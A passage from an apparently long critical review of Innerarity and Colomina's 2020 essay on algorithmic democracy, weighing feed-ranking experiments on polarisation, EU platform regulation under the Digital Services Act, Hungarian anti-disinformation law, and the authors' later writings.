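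In the experiment on X, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one did change users' opinions. Their ranking of policy issues became more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

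Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that users began to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and still saw those accounts' posts after it was turned off. If this is right, the Facebook experiments may have found no effect because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. It would also be harder to separate filter bubbles from echo chambers, since people would be choosing whom to follow from accounts an algorithm had shown them. But only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

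Even so, these are opinions, not separate truths. Two people can disagree about whether prosecutors should pursue Trump while agreeing on what he did. Fewer of the experiments have tested factual belief, and those that have found no effect. The longest of them, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Its 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives, one of which added stories from 95 credible news sources. Taken together, the five alternatives did not affect how much people knew about the news.

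### Hostility between parties

Political scientists often measure affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party's supporters, by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each side from 0 to 100 degrees. Neither the Facebook experiments nor the switch between X's own feeds affected this dislike. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded from the Meta results that changing feeds has limits as a way to depolarise people.

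Two later experiments changed something else and found an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down the feed. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each effect is as large as three or more years of the rise in American partisan hostility. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that they removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns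 about censorship. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details of the experiment.

Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect over a much longer period. Four of their five alternatives aimed to reduce polarisation, for instance by promoting posts that showed curiosity or compassion. On average, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly more time on X, but less on Facebook and Reddit.

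The simplest way to reconcile these results is that hostile posts make people more hostile, whereas posts from people they agree with mostly do not. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including non-political ones, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts specifically. This explanation weakens the essay's claim that polarisation comes from living among the like-minded, because a feed full of insults could polarise people even if the insults came from every side.

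The positive results are also easy to overinterpret. They show that a ranking algorithm can make people more or less hostile, by one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale, but not that the platforms' own algorithms have made people more hostile than they would otherwise have been. The comparison on X that came closest to testing this found no difference.

### Before and after the platforms

The experiments compare one feed with another, but the essay's claim is about a change between two eras. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a world without social media. The nearest substitute is to take them off a platform for a while, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This suggests that platforms have effects beyond ranking, but people who leave Facebook still live among people who use it. Experiments that change a few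 thousand feeds have a similar limitation. They may understate the effect of changing everyone's feed, because politicians and other users would then adapt to the new rules. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects in that case, which is plausible but untested. All these experiments took place in the United States, with its two hostile parties, and their results may not apply to the European democracies that most concern Innerarity and Colomina.

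The first steps of the essay's story are the best supported. Nobody seriously disputes the abundance of content, and X's treatment of news organisations is direct evidence that an algorithm can weaken traditional intermediaries. That loss may matter more than Innerarity and Colomina recognise. According to *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), the neutral accounts that reached across political divides on Twitter mostly belonged to major traditional news outlets, the type of source that X's algorithm now demotes. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding news to people's feeds was also one of the two alternatives that reduced polarisation on their own. Still, users of X's algorithmic feed did not stop following news outlets, and no experiment has tested the decline of parties, unions or parliaments.

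The essay's argument is weaker from its claim about silos onwards. Most people's feeds lean towards their own side without shutting out the other, and their effects on hostility are small and depend more on the tone of posts than on whether the reader agrees with them. The claim that gives the essay its title, that separate feeds lead to separate truths, has the least evidence. Experiments have not found this effect so far, but they have lasted months at most, and people's beliefs about the world may take years to diverge.

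## What should democracies do, and who has taken the proposals up?

Most of the doubts about separate truths do not weaken the proposals on pages 19 to 22, because the proposals are mainly about power. A company that decides which news millions of people see first is powerful whether or not its decisions divide them. On page 20 Innerarity and Colomina ask how holding public debate in privately owned spaces affects democratic control, and the experiments on feeds do not resolve that question.

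Innerarity and Colomina first ask for limits on the fight against false news. They want regulation to be sober, effective and above all *garantista*, a Spanish legal term for law that puts the protection of rights first, because they think a democracy must guard against its own powers more than against foreign ones. This reverses the emphasis of the European Parliament's 2016 resolution, which was about foreign propaganda. They also want the EU to look beyond false stories to the platforms' "mechanisms and parameters", meaning how companies decide what people see.

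Companies know an enormous amount about their users, who know very little about the algorithms and business models that exploit this information. Innerarity and Colomina want the EU to reduce that inequality of knowledge, along with the gap between people who are online and those who still have no access. Wider access would make citizens more equal, but it would also bring more of them onto the platforms that worry Innerarity and Colomina, who write on page 15 that the internet's spread to more people helps users find allies and converts.

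Finally, they want the EU to build its own model for managing and analysing data. They say private companies in Silicon Valley accumulate information about society for profit, while the Chinese state concentrates it for social control. They say little about the European alternative, except that the European Commission often calls data a "public good" and wants common "data spaces" in strategic sectors. Pooling data about health or transport would not change how a social network ranks the news. The General Data Protection Regulation, which they do not mention, would have been a better place to start, since it was already a European model of a sort. Innerarity, Colomina Saló and Cantero Gamito (2024) note in *Introducción. Desigualdad algorítmica* that this law, in force since May 2018, requires meaningful human involvement in automated decisions.

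### Private censors and public ones

Two warnings about censorship underlie these proposals. The first concerns the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and advertising industry bodies adopted in October 2018. Innerarity and Colomina explain that the EU chose to negotiate with the platforms because its member states saw the risk differently and had different laws and media. In their view, the result made Silicon Valley "a kind of private censor" of what people share.

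"Censor" is too strong a word, because the code stated that governments should not compel companies to delete lawful posts merely for being false, and that companies should not make it their policy to do so. Many of its commitments concerned other matters, such as political advertising and fake accounts. Companies could also remove posts under their own terms of service before they signed it. But the code did treat them as the EU's partners in policing public debate, without giving any public body the power to penalise them for doing it badly. The complaint is stronger if it is about unaccountable private power, because it then holds even if the companies never delete a true statement.

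Innerarity and Colomina's second warning is that some governments inside the EU, or media under their control, have run their own disinformation campaigns, and that laws supposedly meant to fight disinformation have made it easier to persecute the opposition (p. 21). They call Hungary the prime example, citing a 2019 study by Judit Bayer and colleagues on disinformation and the rule of law. They do not name a Hungarian law or anyone who suffered under one.

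Hungary provided a clearer example too late for them to use. On 30 March 2020, its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods or distorted facts that could hinder the country's protection during an emergency. Such a law can silence people even if no one is convicted. A doctor who wanted to say that hospitals were short of ventilators, for example, would have had to consider whether a prosecutor might call the statement distorted.

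Part of the danger in Hungary comes from a government that dominates its institutions, and the same law would probably do less harm in a country with independent courts. But laws usually outlast the governments that pass them, so a parliament that trusts the present government with a power to punish falsehood also has to trust the next one. This is a practical reason for the restraint that Innerarity and Colomina want, and it does not depend on the philosophical case against fixing truth by law.

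### Ethics or law?

"The digital revolution does not need censorship, it needs ethics," Innerarity and Colomina write on page 21. This is a weak programme. If a platform finds that angry posts keep people online longer, its engineers may think it wrong to promote such posts, but if the company stops, it may lose advertising income to a competitor that carries on. Unlike an appeal to conscience, a law that binds both companies removes this disadvantage.

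Transparency has the same problem. A company that profits from keeping its algorithm secret has little reason to explain it, and an outsider cannot tell whether a voluntary explanation is complete. Innerarity and Colomina note that search algorithms are rarely transparent and that on this subject "there is no collaboration". If companies that cooperate on removing content will not cooperate on disclosure, somebody has to compel them. But Innerarity and Colomina do not say which institution should do so or what platforms would be required to do, and they propose no penalty.

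The best reply is that the slogan contrasts ethics with censorship, not with law. A page earlier, Innerarity and Colomina explicitly ask for effective regulation, and in the sentence after the slogan they urge the EU to think about "political, social and legislative transformations". On this reading, the law should govern how platforms work but not whether what people write is true. Officials can make a company reveal its ranking criteria without deciding whether any post is false, which they would have to do to fine someone for a false post.

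This does not settle the matter, because rules about design can also affect speech. If a law required platforms to rank credible sources higher, somebody would have to decide which sources were credible. Disclosure rules mostly avoid this problem. Innerarity and Colomina do not say how far they would go in regulating design.

### What the EU has done since

The EU has since done much of what Innerarity and Colomina asked for, though there is no sign that their essay influenced it. The most important step was the Digital Services Act of October 2022. In the undergraduate law thesis *La veracidad como valor jurídico en los tiempos de la democracia liberal*, Gallego Malanda (2026) argues that the main contribution of the EU's new digital rules is to move responsibility from individual users to platforms and AI developers. The rules do this by requiring transparency, audits and the management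 of "systemic risks", meaning the harm that a very large service could do to society as a whole.

Under the Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year the risks it poses to civic debate and elections, among other things. The assessment must consider the algorithms that select and rank the platform's content, known as recommender systems, and the company must then reduce the risks it finds. Independent auditors check whether it has complied. All but the smallest platforms must state the main criteria their recommender systems use, and the largest must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. The Commission can fine the largest companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

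These are the kinds of duties and penalties that the essay lacked, and they apply to the "mechanisms and parameters" that Innerarity and Colomina wanted the EU to examine. The right to a feed without profiling may achieve little, since experiments found that switching people to a chronological feed had little effect on their opinions. Researchers' access to data looks more valuable. The Facebook experiments of 2020 could take place only because Meta agreed to them, whereas the Act lets approved researchers request the data they need to study systemic risks.

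The Act is less reassuring about private censorship. It does not make disinformation illegal as such, and platforms must give users reasons for removing or demoting their posts and let them complain. But harm to civic debate is vague, and a company that fears a fine may hide lawful posts. The philosopher Astrid Wagner, in *Deliberación, polarización y posverdad* (2023), writes that the EU's new rules oblige platforms not to encourage the spread of disinformation but leave a lot of room for interpretation. Companies still decide first what damages public debate. The Commission now supervises them, and it is one of the democracy's "own powers" that Innerarity and Colomina wanted to restrain.

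Wagner also gives users a larger part than Innerarity and Colomina do. She thinks people can't be expected to recognise every false story, especially one that comes with graphs and references, but can be expected to know how platforms compete for their attention and to know the common methods of manipulation. She calls this structural responsibility. It complements the essay's approach, because a published list of ranking criteria will help only if some people can understand it.

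A stricter version of the 2018 code followed in June 2022, and in February 2025 the Commission endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from that July. Signing is still voluntary, and Twitter left in 2023, but auditors now examine whether the largest platforms that do sign keep their commitments. These audits partly address the complaint about unaccountable private power, and a company that leaves the code remains subject to the Act.

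In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. It found that X's paid blue check marks were deceptive, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings required the Commission to decide whether a post was true, so the case shows that a regulator can penalise a platform without becoming a censor. But the fine did not address how X ranks posts, which is closer to the essay's main concern. Gallego Malanda warns that the rules' effect will depend on how the EU applies them, and that many systems are so opaque that it remains hard to establish who is responsible for what they do, however much documentation the law requires.

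### Who has cited the essay?

The essay seems to have received little scholarly attention. The only easily found work that cites it is Valle-Jiménez and Pinilla-Escobar's *Información, democracia y libertad en la era de la segmentación* (2023), an article from Colombia about how personalised content affects democracy. They quote the essay twice at length, both times for its diagnosis, not its proposals.

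The first passage Valle-Jiménez and Pinilla-Escobar quote, from page 15 of the essay, is about users who look for others like themselves and believe rumours that suit their view of the world. They present this behaviour as a consequence of the structure that algorithms impose on communication. But the passage describes people seeking out company of their own accord and does not mention algorithms. It therefore makes a weaker claim than the one it is cited for, although Innerarity and Colomina do blame algorithms a page later.

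Valle-Jiménez and Pinilla-Escobar use the second quotation, about the decline of the press, parties and unions, to support an argument about journalism. They think journalists should report what people need to know, even if it is unwelcome, rather than copy the platforms by giving each reader what that reader likes. They also think journalists might win back some of their lost audience by checking facts properly. This gives the lost intermediaries a more definite task than Innerarity and Colomina did in 2020, when they wrote only that people need interpreters who can put facts in context and assess them critically.

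Direct criticism of the essay is also hard to find, though a full citation search might find some. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that other scholars agree with the essay, because some who write on the same subject do not cite it. Wagner does not, and neither does Gallego Malanda, who uses "algorithmic liberal democracy" as a central concept and cites both a newspaper column by Innerarity and the article that follows the essay in the same issue of the journal.

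### What the authors kept and changed

In December 2024, Innerarity and Colomina introduced an issue of the same journal on algorithmic inequality, together with the law professor Marta Cantero Gamito. They describe an "algorithmic colonisation" of the public sphere, similar to the "technological colonisation" of public space in the 2020 essay. But they are now more concerned with discrimination, such as automated profiling that treats ethnic minorities unfairly, than with what citizens know. Only one of the articles they introduce, by Saura García and Calvo, is mainly about the manipulation of public opinion.

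In *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, which is about government by algorithm, Innerarity (2024) clarifies what the essay said about truth. He again describes politics as a conflict of interpretations that requires guaranteed pluralism, and adds that the ultimate argument for democracy is "not epistemic but decisional". He thinks democracies make better decisions than the alternatives, but that their legitimacy comes from the citizens' power to decide, whether they use it well or badly.

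This removes an awkwardness in the essay, which argued for true information while denying that democracy aims at truth. Citizens can want accurate information because they want to decide well, and still have the right to decide when they get something wrong. This does not fully answer epistemic democrats, who would ask why anyone should value citizens' power to decide if they usually used it badly. Innerarity would probably reply that nobody else has a better claim to that power, since he thinks democracy starts from not knowing what a good decision is and from distrust of anyone who claims to know.

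Innerarity's 2025 book, *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, takes up the first of the essay's two senses of algorithmic democracy, in which machines help to govern. He criticises a "democracy of recommendations" in an interview about the book, UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*. Such a democracy would infer what people want from their digital footprints, as Amazon does when it suggests products. He objects that what people want depends on what they say they want. He told Pedro Silverio (2025) that citizens also have to consider their wishes and whether these are compatible with other people's. A record of clicks cannot do this for them, so public debate would still be needed even if algorithms predicted their preferences perfectly.

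Innerarity's view of ethics and his tone have both shifted. When the UOC interviewer says that he rejects "ethical add-ons" as a sufficient check on AI and asks what he would do instead, he answers that people should intervene explicitly, and even politically, throughout the life of an AI system. This demands more than the 2020 slogan but still does not specify an institution. The essay only criticized secrecy, whereas he now also wants to distinguish kinds of opacity and require the right level of transparency for each. The essay described an existential challenge to democracy, but he now calls his book a sedative for "digital hysteria", by which he means both inflated hopes and exaggerated panic.

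Innerarity has changed least on censorship. In *The coming disinformation*, a conversation that the communications consultancy LLYC published in May 2026, he argues that measures against disinformation must fully respect freedom of expression, or they may create a bigger problem than they solve. He accepts that this will give manipulators more room than they should have. The journalist Pepa Bueno objects that freedom of expression cannot cover everything, in particular campaigns that destroy the lives of people who think differently. Her objection also exposes a gap in the essay, because such campaigns can do their damage with true information or mere insults, which rules about falsehood would not cover.

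In the same conversation, Innerarity supports fact-checking for crude lies but thinks it cannot settle most political arguments. He recalls that after the Great Recession, people argued for almost a year about whether the crisis was over, because left and right had different ideas of a healthy economy. He says he knows which idea was better but would not call one true and the other false. Some of that dispute was surely factual, since anyone could look up the unemployment rate, but no statistic could show how low it had to fall before the crisis was over.

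He now thinks the main problem is that people are lost in a disorder that manipulators exploit but did not create. The essay already suggested this on page 15, where it describes the inability to handle complex information as more worrying than deliberate distortion. He wants to bring back intermediaries without their old privileges. He remembers a provincial town where the director of the only newspaper behaved like a feudal lord and readers could make themselves heard only by writing him a letter. He does not want to return to that, but he wants someone to filter and prioritise information on grounds they can justify. The LLYC conversation leaves open who would choose these people and what would stop them from becoming the old kind of gatekeeper.
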